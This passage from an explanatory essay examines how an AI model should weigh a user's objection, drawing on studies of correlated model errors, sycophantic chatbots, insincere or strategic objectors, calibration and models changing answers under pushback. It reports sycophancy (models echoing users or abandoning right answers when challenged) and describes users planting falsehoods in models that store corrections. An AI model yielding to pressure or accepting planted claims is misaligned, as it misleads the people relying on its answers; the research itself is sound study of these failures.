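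Two objections can also have a combined ratio above 9. Barnett points out that people with complementary skills may rarely make the same mistake. If two objectors never wrongly reject the same answer, any answer that both reject must be wrong.

### The user quotes another chatbot

A user who writes "ChatGPT says that's wrong" has named a source for the objection but given no reasons. If the user is only passing on the verdict, the assistant has just one opinion to weigh, the other chatbot's, and language models tend to make the same mistakes.

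Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company chose the same wrong option more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

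Recent models' errors also overlap a lot. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). By one measure, the three judges together provided about as much information as 1.4 independent judges. Adjusting for question difficulty, as measured by how smaller open models did, hardly changed the correlation among frontier models, which suggests that hard questions don't explain most of it.

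*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for human forecasters. The assistant should therefore gain more confidence when a well-informed person agrees with it than when an equally accurate chatbot does.

Correlated errors make agreement weaker evidence, but they don't weaken disagreement. Suppose the assistant and another chatbot each get 92% of yes-or-no questions right, and their errors have a correlation of 0.56. If the other chatbot agrees, the assistant's confidence should rise from 0.92 to only 0.95, compared with 0.99 if their errors were independent. If it disagrees, exactly one of them is wrong, and each is equally likely to be wrong, so the assistant's confidence should fall to 0.5 however strongly their errors are correlated. The correlation does make disagreements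 rarer, at about 6% of questions instead of 15%.

A source that shares much of the assistant's training and still disagrees can be informative. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett, 2026) measures how improbable the words of one model's answer are under a second model. This can flag confident errors that the first model's own uncertainty would miss.

Disagreement between even two copies of one model can help identify wrong answers. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) compared copies of a small model that stored its numbers with different precision. The model's own uncertainty separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of 0.682, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Disagreement between the copies scored slightly higher, and disagreement between the model's answers when the options were reordered scored higher still. But when one copy was so imprecise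 that its answers were nearly random, one measure of disagreement between the copies scored 0.410, worse than chance, because that copy disagreed most with the better copy's confident answers.

The source must therefore be competent as well as different. Hossain and colleagues found that frontier models and small open models shared few errors, with a correlation of 0.07, but the small models were right only about 66% of the time. An objection from a small model should therefore lower the assistant's confidence only slightly, from 0.92 to about 0.87.

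A user may also say that several chatbots all reject the assistant's answer. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models all failed the same mathematics problem 5.2% of the time, more than twice as often as the correlations between pairs of models predicted. Agreement among chatbots can therefore be weaker evidence than those correlations suggest. A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best single model, as in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best model on 90.5%. And a user who consulted five chatbots but quotes only the one that disagreed has left out four opinions that support the assistant's answer.

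### When the other chatbot was repeating the user

The other chatbot may have taken its answer from the user. If the user asked it, "Didn't that bridge open in 1876?" and it agreed, its reply adds little to what the user already thought.

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) tested how this kind of echo affects people. They recruited 557 participants for a version of the psychologist Peter Wason's rule-guessing puzzle. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6 and tried to work out the rule behind it, which was that all three numbers must be even. In each of three rounds, they typed a guess and rated how likely it was to be correct, from 0 to 100. Between rounds, a chatbot running GPT-5.1 gave them another sequence.

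The groups differed in how the chatbot chose its sequences. For someone who guessed "increases by 2", a chatbot instructed to confirm guesses might offer 8-10-12, and one instructed to challenge them might offer 2-8-14. Another chatbot gave random even numbers, and the default chatbot had no instructions on which sequences to choose.

| Chatbot's sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence, in points |
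|---|---|---|
| Default | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| Confirmed the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Challenged the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

In the group that used a fifth chatbot, which was told to be enthusiastic and agreeable, 11.8% found the rule. About 500 participants gave enough answers for each analysis. The default chatbot's results were close to those of the chatbot that confirmed guesses, and far worse than those of random sequences. The difference in discovery rates between the confirming and challenging groups could be due to chance. The puzzle was also abstract and low-stakes, so people might react differently when they care about the answer.

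Batista and Griffiths also prove that this can happen to perfectly rational people who don't realise that the chatbot is choosing examples to fit their guess. Suppose many people are choosing between two rules, and 60% guess the first and 40% the second. If a chatbot gives each person examples of the rule they guessed, the split will on average stay at 60 to 40, but each person will tend to become surer of their guess.

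When a user says "ChatGPT agrees with me," an assistant should be slow to count this as a second objection. Marinov recommends getting each model's first assessment without showing it the user's view or other models' answers, but the assistant rarely knows whether the user did that.

### Sources the assistant has already used

Suppose the user says that a local history website gives 1876, and the assistant's training text probably included that website. If the assistant's confidence of 0.8 already reflects the website, lowering it again would count the same evidence twice.

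But a model doesn't always use what it learned. Marinov describes research in which models answered specialised scientific questions with other information added to the prompt. In more than 60% of cases, they failed to use knowledge they had already shown. By Barnett's test, if the assistant could have predicted that the website gives 1876, it has probably allowed for that already. If it would have expected 1874, the quotation is new evidence.

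Shared text could also explain why models make the same mistakes. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.59 between different models' errors on estimation questions, which makes 30 answers worth about 1.65 independent ones. Flawed questions or a faulty answer key would have the same effect, though. If a popular page has the wrong date for the bridge, a user who relies on it will usually agree with an assistant that learned from it. A user who objects has probably relied on something else or remembered the page differently.

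The user may even have got the date from the assistant. Suppose the assistant said that the bridge opened in 1874, "although some sources give 1876", and the user replies, "No, it was 1876." The assistant already took those sources into account when it set its confidence at 0.8, so hearing its own caveat repeated gives it no new evidence. But Lackey's point about filtering still applies, because a user who chooses 1876 over 1874 may have a reason, such as a vague memory of a plaque.

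The user may also report that the assistant said 1876 yesterday. If the assistant's 0.8 means it answers 1874 about 80% of the time, an occasional different answer is expected and should hardly change its confidence. If it normally gives the same answer every time, yesterday's answer deserves more attention.

### When the same user objects three times

If the first "No" has a likelihood ratio of 3, an assistant that treated three "No"s as independent would calculate a combined ratio of 27, and its confidence would fall from 0.8 to 0.13. But someone who has just objected will probably object again if the assistant stands by its answer, whether or not they are right.

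Suppose that whenever the assistant merely repeats itself, 95% of users who are right object again, and so do 90% of those who are mistaken. Each repeated objection then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.06. The first objection lowers the assistant's confidence to 0.57, and the next two lower it only to 0.54.

A repeated objection is stronger evidence if the assistant has since given the user evidence likely to change a mistaken person's mind. Suppose it shows the user an archive page that gives 1874, and 90% of users who are right still object, but only 30% of those who are mistaken do. The second "No" then has a likelihood ratio of 3, the same as the first, although the assistant must also count the archive page as evidence for 1874.

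## What if the user does not mean the objection?

Theories of disagreement are about people who believe what they say. Christensen's friend believes each share of the bill is $45, so her answer should make him doubt his own. A user who writes "No, that's wrong" may not believe it. If they only want to see how the assistant reacts, their objection is not evidence about the bridge.

### Why people dispute answers they accept

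Some users are testing the assistant. *If My Toy Could Talk* (Xiao, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026) describes a school workshop in which children aged seven to nine designed talking AI versions of their own toys. Of the 68 children who tested their toys in conversation, 19 told the toy something false. One child said that the Very Hungry Caterpillar ate two pears on Wednesday, was told it was Tuesday, and later repeated the claim. Some of the 19 may have made honest mistakes, but a child who repeats a claim after hearing the correction is probably checking whether the toy will change its answer.

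Adults also say things to chatbots just to test them. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) quotes a Reddit user who fed ChatGPT bad business ideas to see whether it would push back. Others pretended to be someone else. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) describes people who tested an older chatbot, Zo, and seemed to feel they had won when they "defeated" it.

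Some users are joking or playing devil's advocate. A law student might reject everything the assistant says about a case to hear the best defence of it. Someone selling a car might reject a valuation because they want a higher one. A few users try to plant a false statement, hoping that the assistant will repeat it or act on it later. A bare objection can't plant a particular falsehood, since it doesn't name one, but it can make the assistant give up the true answer before the user suggests a false one.

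### Mixing sincere and indiscriminate objectors

Suppose sincere users object to 40% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones, as in the earlier example, while everyone else objects half the time whatever the answer. Let *s* be the share of users who are sincere, *w* and *v* the rates at which they object to wrong and right answers, and *u* the rate at which the others object. The likelihood ratio of an objection from an unknown user is

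[*sw* + (1 − *s*)*u*] / [*sv* + (1 − *s*)*u*].

| Share of users who are sincere | Likelihood ratio | Confidence after an objection, starting from 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8 | 0.33 |
| 90% | 4.3 | 0.48 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 0.71 |

A small group of indiscriminate users can make a large share of the mistaken objections, because sincere users rarely object to right answers. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers, 800 of them right, and 10% of its users are indiscriminate. The sincere users make 72 valid objections and 36 mistaken ones. The indiscriminate users make 10 valid objections and 40 mistaken ones, which is more than half of all the mistaken objections.

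How often insincere users object matters as much as how many of them there are. If they objected only 5% of the time and 90% of users were sincere, the ratio would be 7.3, close to the original 8.

Users who object indiscriminately make an objection weaker evidence that the answer is wrong, but they can't make it evidence that the answer is right, because an objection remains at least as likely after a wrong answer as after a right one. Testers who know the right answer can. Suppose half of all users are testers who object to 50% of right answers and never to wrong ones. An objection is then 0.73 times as likely after a wrong answer as after a right one, so it should raise the assistant's confidence from 0.8 to 0.85.

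I know of no good estimate of how many users of current assistants are insincere. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports that when Meta opened its chatbot BlenderBot 3 to the public, crowdworkers judged 31% of people's messages to be of poor quality, but that figure includes messages that were merely off topic or incorrect. *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) found trolling or hostility in 21% of a chatbot's conversations with people chosen because they had posted toxic comments.

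Developers who measure objection rates in real conversations don't need this number, since the rates already include insincere objections. Discounting Huang's ratios of 1.2 and 1.7 for insincerity, for example, would count it twice. But the rates may not apply to a different group of users. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) note in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* that people in WildChat, the collection Huang used, were mostly doing everyday tasks, while those in LMSYS, another large collection, had come to evaluate models, so LMSYS probably contains more testers.

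A user's record can help show whether they object indiscriminately. Suppose 10% of users do, and one user rejects an answer that an archive page then confirms. The probability that this user objects indiscriminately rises from 0.10 to 0.53, and the likelihood ratio for their next objection falls from 4.3 to 1.6.

Ju and colleagues found that such records are useful in training. They trained a classifier to recognise unsafe messages, using labels from a simulated mix of helpful users and trolls. When half the users gave wrong labels 80% of the time, the classifier's error rate rose from 4% to 31%. Removing individual labels that looked wrong reduced this to 19%, and also removing users with many suspicious labels reduced it to 12%. The same filter made things worse when the trolls supplied only subtly unsafe messages and labelled them all safe. An assistant that sees only one conversation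 also has a much shorter record.

### When yielding is predictable

The formula treats each group's objection rate as fixed. But a user who wants a particular answer can learn how the assistant responds to objections and adjust their own accordingly. Economists call messages that cost nothing to send and that nobody can verify *cheap talk*. In the classic model, from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), a sender who knows something the receiver doesn't sends a message, and the receiver then makes a decision that affects them both. Messages can be more informative when the two have more similar goals.

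Suppose the car seller knows the car's true value, while the assistant knows only that it is between $0 and $10,000, with every value equally likely. The seller wants a valuation $1,000 above the true value. If the assistant believed any figure the seller gave, the seller would exaggerate.

*Cheap Talk* (Wolitzky, 2024) sets out the standard version of the model, in which the seller can credibly say only whether the car is worth more or less than $3,000. The assistant then values it at $6,500 or $1,500. A seller whose car is worth exactly $3,000 wants the assistant to say $4,000, which is $2,500 away from both valuations, so sellers with cars worth more or less than $3,000 have no reason to lie. If sellers wanted $2,500 or more above the true value, nothing they said would be credible.

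A user who wants the assistant to drop its answer, right or wrong, is in a worse position than this seller. Wolitzky points out that if the sender always wants the same one of two actions, the sender's messages carry no information in any equilibrium (a situation in which neither side would gain by changing its behaviour alone).

Suppose 90% of users are sincere, and the assistant drops an answer whenever an objection should bring its confidence below 0.5. The other 10% want to get rid of answers they dislike, so once they learn this rule they object every time. The assistant's policy of yielding therefore makes every objection weaker evidence of an error. The likelihood ratio falls to 3.2, and an objection lowers the assistant's confidence only to 0.56. By its own rule, the assistant should now keep its answer, even when the objector is sincere.

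Ignoring every objection doesn't solve the problem, because users who know they will be ignored have little reason to correct the assistant. Wolitzky notes that there is always an equilibrium in which the sender's messages contain no information and the receiver ignores them.

The theory is about users who want to influence the answer, so it fits bargaining and planting better than joking or testing. A tester may even want the assistant to stand firm. The theory also gives a reason to trust most people who ask about a bridge, because they want the right date. When both sides want the same thing, the theory's model has an equilibrium in which the sender, here the user, tells the whole truth.

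### Trusting most users and asking for reasons

Some evidence suggests that most complaints are about real faults. If many users objected just to get past a refusal, refusals should be more common before complaints than elsewhere. Liu and colleagues found that refusals made up less than 3% of the replies they sampled, and that the rate was about the same whether the user then complained, praised the reply or did neither. Praise may be less sincere, since some users in the LMSYS data praised a model to encourage it to continue with a harmful task.

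In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) asked models to improve replies that real users had complained about. Gemini 3 Flash resolved the complaint in 89% of cases when given the complaint, and in 70% when not. The 70% figure better suggests that many complaints had a basis, because a model would rarely fix what the user complained about by chance if the complaint were groundless. This is still weak evidence about objections that come without an explanation. Many of the complaints explained what was wrong, an earlier filter had removed more than half of the complaints as matters of personal preference or otherwise irrelevant to other users, and the model that judged the fixes often disagreed with a human annotator.

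Too much suspicion also causes errors. If every user is sincere but the assistant assumes that only half are, an objection leaves its confidence at 0.71 when it should be at 0.33. The assistant will then defend many answers that are probably wrong against users who were trying to help.

The assistant can often avoid guessing by asking, "What makes you think so?" A sincere user can answer in a few seconds, often by mentioning a plaque or a book, or an input that makes the code fail. Someone who was joking is less likely to bother. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) shows why a small burden can matter. In its model of two rivals, messages that place no burden on the sender carry no information, but even a tiny burden that falls more heavily on some senders than others makes them partly informative.

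In the example of 1,000 answers with 10% indiscriminate users, suppose half of the sincere objectors give a reason when asked, but only a tenth of the others do. Even before the assistant considers whether the reason is any good, getting one should lower its confidence from 0.48 to 0.37, and not getting one should raise it to 0.55.

The mere fact that a user gives a reason will count for less as reasons become easier to produce. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied a freelancing website that introduced a tool for writing cover letters. Before the tool, employers were more likely to contact applicants whose letters closely matched the job. Afterwards, that correlation fell by 52%, and employers paid more attention to applicants' work histories. A user can likewise ask a chatbot for a plausible reason why 1874 is wrong. The assistant should therefore give most weight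 to reasons it can check, such as a page it can open.

Checking matters most when an assistant stores what users tell it. In *Truth for Believable AI*, Cochinescu (2026) had a very small model accept a correction to a stored belief if its confidence in the belief was below 0.75 or if a collection of documents supported the user. The model accepted 44% of true corrections and 15% of false ones. Under this rule, a user would need support from the documents to change a date the model held with 0.8 confidence, but could change one held with 0.7 confidence even if the documents contradicted the new date. This would make it easy for someone to plant a falsehood deliberately.

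### What scripted objections can show

In most experiments on how models respond to objections, the user doesn't mean them, because the researchers wrote the objections in advance. In Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues' *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026), the scripted user pushes a particular answer for three turns, and that answer is always wrong when the question has a known answer. Huang, Kwak and An's *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) had GPT-4o write the messages, all arguing for false answers. Over four rounds, these messages moved the older model GPT-4o-mini from a right answer to a wrong one on 16% of general-knowledge questions and 57% of medical ones.

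With scripts, researchers can keep the user's objection the same and change one other thing to see what makes a model give in. They can also find out how a model would treat a determined user who is always wrong.

Tests in which a scripted user is always wrong can't show whether a model gives real users the right weight, because a model that never changes its answer gets the best score. Yang and colleagues found that, on hard logic puzzles, models adopted the user's answer in 35.5% of conversations about puzzles they couldn't solve and 3.5% of those about puzzles they could. Following a confident user on a puzzle the model can't solve may be sensible if such users are usually right, and the model can't detect that this one is following a script. *FIGS* (2026) makes a related criticism of SycEval, an earlier test that counts any change of answer after a scripted rebuttal as sycophancy, even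 when the change is justified.

Whether objections raise or lower accuracy can depend on who objects. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 800 of them right, and when challenged it abandons right answers and corrects wrong ones at the rates Lee measured for Qwen3-4B. If a script challenged every answer, the model would lose 109 right answers and gain 86. If sincere users objected to 5% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, it would lose about 5 and gain about 35.

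Simulated users don't follow a fixed script, but the GPT-based simulator that Huang tested was unrealistic in more than its sensitivity to errors. It objected equally often whether the assistant had challenged or endorsed the user's position, while real users objected more after a challenge. In one conversation, the assistant endorsed a real user's mistaken argument about black holes, and the user restated it. The simulator, playing the same user, explained why the argument was wrong. The effect of a challenge on two Claude-based simulators was closer to its effect on real users, but these simulators objected far more often than real users did, after up to half of the challenges.

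## What if the assistant's confidence is badly calibrated?

In the bridge example, the assistant is right 80% of the time when it says 0.8. Real assistants are often less well calibrated. Suppose one says it is 0.95 confident in 1874, but only 70% of the answers it gives with that confidence are right. A user then makes an objection with a likelihood ratio of 4. Starting from 0.95, the assistant lowers its odds from 19 to 4.75, a probability of 0.83, and keeps its answer. If it had started from its actual accuracy of 70%, the odds would have fallen from 2.33 to 0.58, a probability of 0.37, and it would have doubted 1874. It wrongly keeps its answer even though it applies Bayes' rule correctly and knows the objection's exact likelihood ratio.

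Underconfidence causes the opposite mistake. An assistant that states 60% confidence but is right 90% of the time would drop to 27% after the same objection, when it should drop only to 69%.

### Calibration and discrimination

Researchers most often measure calibration with the *expected calibration error* (ECE). They sort answers into bins by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps:

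ECE = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|.

The *Brier score* is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated confidence and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At 0.8 confidence, a right answer adds 0.04 to the total and a wrong one adds 0.64, so lower scores are better.

As *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* points out, a model can bring its ECE close to zero by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. It would then be calibrated but lack *discrimination*, the ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. A common measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

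Suppose three assistants answer the same questions. Each gets 95% of the easier half right and 65% of the harder half, but they state different confidences.

| Confidence on easier half | Confidence on harder half | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.73 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.73 |

The overconfident assistant in the bottom row has the worst ECE and Brier score, but developers can easily correct it by replacing its 0.99 with 0.95 and its 0.95 with 0.65. They can't do the same for the assistant that always says 0.80. After an objection with a ratio of 4, that assistant's confidence would fall to 0.5 on every question, which gives it no basis for choosing which answers to defend. The confidence of the assistant in the middle row would fall to 0.83 on the easier questions and 0.32 on the harder ones.

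### Calibrated on which questions?

Calibration is an average over a set of questions, and users don't object to a random sample of answers. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers at 0.8 confidence, half about famous bridges and half about obscure ones. If 98% of the first half and 62% of the second are right, the assistant is perfectly calibrated overall because 80% of its answers are right.

Now suppose users dispute only the answers about obscure bridges, perhaps because they live nearby. They object to 10% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, which makes 31 mistaken objections and 76 valid ones. Only 29% of the disputed answers are right, but an assistant that started with a confidence of 0.8 and applied the ratio of 4 between those two rates would end up at 0.5.

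The mistake is to combine a confidence measured on all bridges with a ratio measured on obscure ones. Developers would get the right figure by measuring both on obscure bridges, or by measuring both on all 1,000 answers, where the ratio is 9.8. But if users began to dispute famous bridges too, the second method would give one average for both kinds, which would be too low for famous bridges and too high for obscure ones.

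A model's calibration can vary widely between kinds of question. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions of four kinds: physical puzzles, exact calculations, requests for a particular word in a well-known book, and questions a model could only guess at, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on the puzzles and the book questions but slightly underconfident on the unknowable ones. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds.

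### How well calibrated are recent models?

Three studies from 2026 report average stated confidence alongside accuracy. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) asked models to name the author of a piece of writing. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, included a quiz on reading charts. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked a model how likely it was to settle each of a set of open geometry conjectures, then had it try.

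| Task | Model | Average stated confidence | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an author | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43% | 5% |
| Naming an author | Gemini 4 Carbon | 23% | 17% |
| Naming an author | GPT-6.1 Sol | 14% | 11% |
| Reading charts | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 84% |
| Reading charts | GPT-5.6 Sol | 98% | 97% |
| Reading charts | Claude Fable 5 | 89% | 97% |
| Settling conjectures | ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra | 62% | 10% |

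In the charts, answers given with 98% confidence were correct at quite different rates for Gemini and GPT. A user who sees only the confidence figure can't tell which rate applies.

The gap on the conjectures is partly due to how Khaitan and colleagues chose them. The model picked problems that it rated as having at least a 50% chance of being solved by it, and this way of choosing tends to favor problems whose difficulty has been underestimated. Its forecasts still distinguished fairly well between the problems it solved and those it didn't, with an AUROC of 0.71. It solved 4 of the 17 problems it had given at least a 75% chance, and 5 of the other 70.

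Selection also affects Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 very hard questions. Its leaderboard lists calibration errors of 20 to 57 percentage points for the ten most accurate models, compared with more than 80 for the models tested when the exam first appeared. But contributors had to submit questions that several leading models failed, so the exam includes many questions on which models' confidence is misleading. The same models may be much better calibrated on the questions people usually ask.

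Some recent models are better calibrated than their predecessors. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), most models tested in June 2026 were overconfident, by up to 29 points. A month later, GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy, and Claude Fable 5's was about 6 points below its accuracy.

Even in leading models, confidence can be a poor guide to which answers are right. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether six of these models could guess an author's age. In five, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether the guess was right or tended to be higher when it was wrong.

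These tests measure confidence before anyone objects. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) argues that confidence also needs to stay calibrated as a conversation continues. That may be harder because, according to Alnasser and colleagues, Kumaran and colleagues found that models overrate their first answers and then overreact to contradiction.

### What preference training does to confidence

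Developers first train a language model to predict text, then train it on people's preferences between answers. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains why the first stage tends to produce good calibration. This stage penalizes a model for giving low probability to the text that actually comes next. If the model put 70% of its probability on answers that were right only 60% of the time, it could reduce its penalty by moving some of that probability elsewhere. Training should find such an easy improvement, as long as the model can predict its answer before it starts writing. Preference training rewards the answers people prefer, so it doesn't correct overconfidence in this way.

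Nakkiran and colleagues tested models' calibration by asking each question 50 times and treating the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. Models trained only to predict text were well calibrated when they answered directly. Those with further training were often overconfident. In one family of 7-billion-parameter models, the original and a version trained to imitate good answers were fairly well calibrated, but a version also trained on preferences was not. Step-by-step reasoning also worsened calibration, sometimes by making models underconfident. On school mathematics, the most common answer was nearly always right even when its share was well below 100%.

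*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. On a standard set of multiple-choice questions, the assistants were about 5 points more accurate, but their expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.16 higher on average. For the smaller Qwen3 model, this error rose from 0.04 to 0.24.

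They also found that models were more confident in answers presented as their own. They showed the models the same answers, sometimes as the model's own and sometimes as the user's, and asked how likely each was to be right. Confidence was on average 16 to 27 points higher when the answer was presented as the model's own, depending on how the researchers measured it. If the assistant says 1874 and the user says 1876, the assistant may therefore favour 1874 partly because it gave that answer. Calibration improved when the researchers presented the model's answer as the user's before asking how likely it was to be right.

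Overconfidence after preference training need not come from learning to agree with people. When *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained a model to agree with users, its expected calibration error rose by only 0.006, which could be due to chance. Developers can train for calibration directly. A method in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) improved calibration across 16 benchmarks, as well as how well the model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

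Outsiders often can't check whether a developer has done this. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 showed how training on human feedback had affected the model's calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* found no similar figures in the reports on nine more recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### Consistent but wrong

A badly calibrated assistant may still revise its confidence consistently. BASIL, the method developed by Atwell and colleagues, tests for this without needing to know the right answer. In one task, a model considers whether it was moral for Anna to skip a friend's wedding because it was too far away. The researchers ask for four probabilities:

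- the *prior*, that skipping the wedding was moral;
- two *likelihoods*, that a piece of evidence would be true if skipping it was moral and if it wasn't (for instance, that Anna is supporting three children and can't take more days off);
- the *posterior*, that skipping it was moral given this evidence.

Suppose the model outputs a prior of 0.4 and likelihoods of 0.3 and 0.1. Bayes' rule then requires a posterior of 0.12/(0.12 + 0.06), or 0.67. If the model outputs 0.85, it has updated too far given its own prior and likelihoods, and the difference of 0.18 is its *Bayesian error*.

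In one of the other two tasks, models predict how a conversation will end, such as whether two negotiators will reach a deal. In the other, they judge whether an action is socially acceptable, using the country where it happens as evidence. Atwell and colleagues ask for each posterior under three conditions. The abstract condition gives only the evidence. In the third-party condition, a named person believes the claim because of that evidence. The user condition uses "I believe" instead.

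All six models in the main comparison moved further towards an opinion when it came from the user than when it came from a third party. From 0.50 in the third-party condition, the average extra shift would take Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.52, Mistral 7B to 0.59 and the smallest Llama model to 0.76. But the models were inconsistent even when nobody gave an opinion. Their typical Bayesian error was about 0.3 in all three conditions.

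Agreeing with the user increased the error when a model had already moved too far and reduced it when the model hadn't moved far enough. Atwell and colleagues consider the reductions accidental because social influence happened to offset a reasoning fault. Both results are almost a matter of arithmetic, since raising a number that is already too high must increase the error. The benchmark also has a problem, because the posterior required by Bayes' rule accounts for Anna's children but gives no weight to the user's opinion. If the user is a good judge of such things, some of what BASIL counts as error in the user condition is a reasonable response.

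Atwell and colleagues then tried to correct the models' calibration. They had known outcomes only for the priors, so they first adjusted those to match how often the claims were true. This made the priors more accurate but increased the Bayesian error. The assistant at the start of this section shows how that can happen. It went from 0.95 to 0.83 after an objection with a ratio of 4, which is consistent with Bayes' rule. If developers correct only the 0.95, to 0.70, the posterior should be 0.37, but the assistant still says 0.83, so its confidence appears to rise from 0.70 to 0.83 in response to the objection.

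The solution is to correct the posterior odds by the same factor as the prior odds. The prior odds fell from 19 to 2.33, so the posterior odds should fall from 4.75 to 0.58, which is a probability of 0.37. When Atwell and colleagues made this correction for all their models, the average Bayesian error fell below its original level.

They also trained the smallest Llama model to give more consistent posteriors, which reduced both its Bayesian error and the extra shift towards the user. But with one of their two training methods, the shift towards a third party's opinion grew from almost nothing to more than half the size of the original shift towards the user, so part of the improvement came from the model treating other people's opinions more like the user's.

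BASIL doesn't measure whether an assistant's confidence is accurate. An assistant that lowers its confidence from 0.95 to 0.83 after a user objects has no Bayesian error, even though its disputed answers are right only 37% of the time. Consistency may be the best available test for moral questions without an agreed answer, but it isn't enough for factual questions such as the date of a bridge.

### Should a badly calibrated assistant yield more?

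An assistant should yield more to a user's objection than its stated confidence suggests if it is overconfident, and less if it is underconfident. If it doesn't know which way it errs, it has no reason to adjust in either direction. Suppose the answers it gives with 80% confidence might be right 70% of the time or 90% of the time, and the two are equally likely. Its chance of being right is still 80%, so an objection should lower its confidence as much as it would if the assistant were well calibrated.

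Telling an assistant to be humbler is a crude remedy because it also lowers confidence in answers that need no correction. The assistant can't work out the right correction by itself either, because calibrating a model requires correct answers from an outside source (*Position*, 2026).

Developers can test the assistant and replace each stated confidence with the accuracy they observe at that level. Khaitan and colleagues' model solved 2 of the 42 problems where its stated confidence was 50–59%, and 3 of the 8 where it was 80–89%. A stated 55% might then become 5%, and a stated 85% might become 38%, although eight problems are too few to rely on. If stated confidence carries no information, as in most of the models that guessed authors' ages, the assistant should start from its overall accuracy on that kind of question.

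Better still, developers could check a sample of disputed answers and group them by stated confidence. For the assistant that states 0.95 confidence, they would find that 37% of its disputed answers were right, without having to estimate its calibration and the likelihood ratio separately. If an answer makes several claims, they would have to check the one the user rejected.

A correction measured on one kind of question could do harm on another. An assistant that is right about 80% of bridges would start at 0.3 if it took 50 points off because of a result on Humanity's Last Exam, which is low enough to drop its answer before anyone had objected. Corrections also go out of date when the model changes. In the study of AI-generated portraits, Llama 4 Maverick needed to lower its confidence by 29 points on average, while GPT-5.6 Sol, tested a month later, needed almost no correction.

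## How much weight do present assistants give to objections?

An assistant that starts with the right confidence can still lower it too much or too little when someone disagrees. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) gave models objections of known strength to measure this error.

### Stubborn and easily swayed at once

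In one experiment, researchers asked a model a question with two options, such as whether the latitude of Ban Pa Sak is 16.8 or 25.3. They measured its confidence by the probabilities it gave the two answer letters, rescaled to match its accuracy. In a second prompt, they told the model that another language model had also answered, and gave that model's accuracy as a figure between 50% and 100%. They either told it that the other model had chosen the same option, told it that the other model had chosen the opposite one, or withheld the choice. The other model didn't exist, so the researchers could make its advice as good or bad as they liked.

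The second prompt either showed the model its own first answer or replaced it with "xx". Unlike people, these models could not remember a first answer that was missing from the prompt, so hiding it showed what a model would do if it had never committed to an answer.

Gemma 3 12B, the model studied most closely, changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. When the advice opposed the first answer, the rates were 85.0% and 39.2%. Showing the answer also raised the model's confidence in it by about 0.21, although it added no information about the city. The effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the visible answer to a different model.

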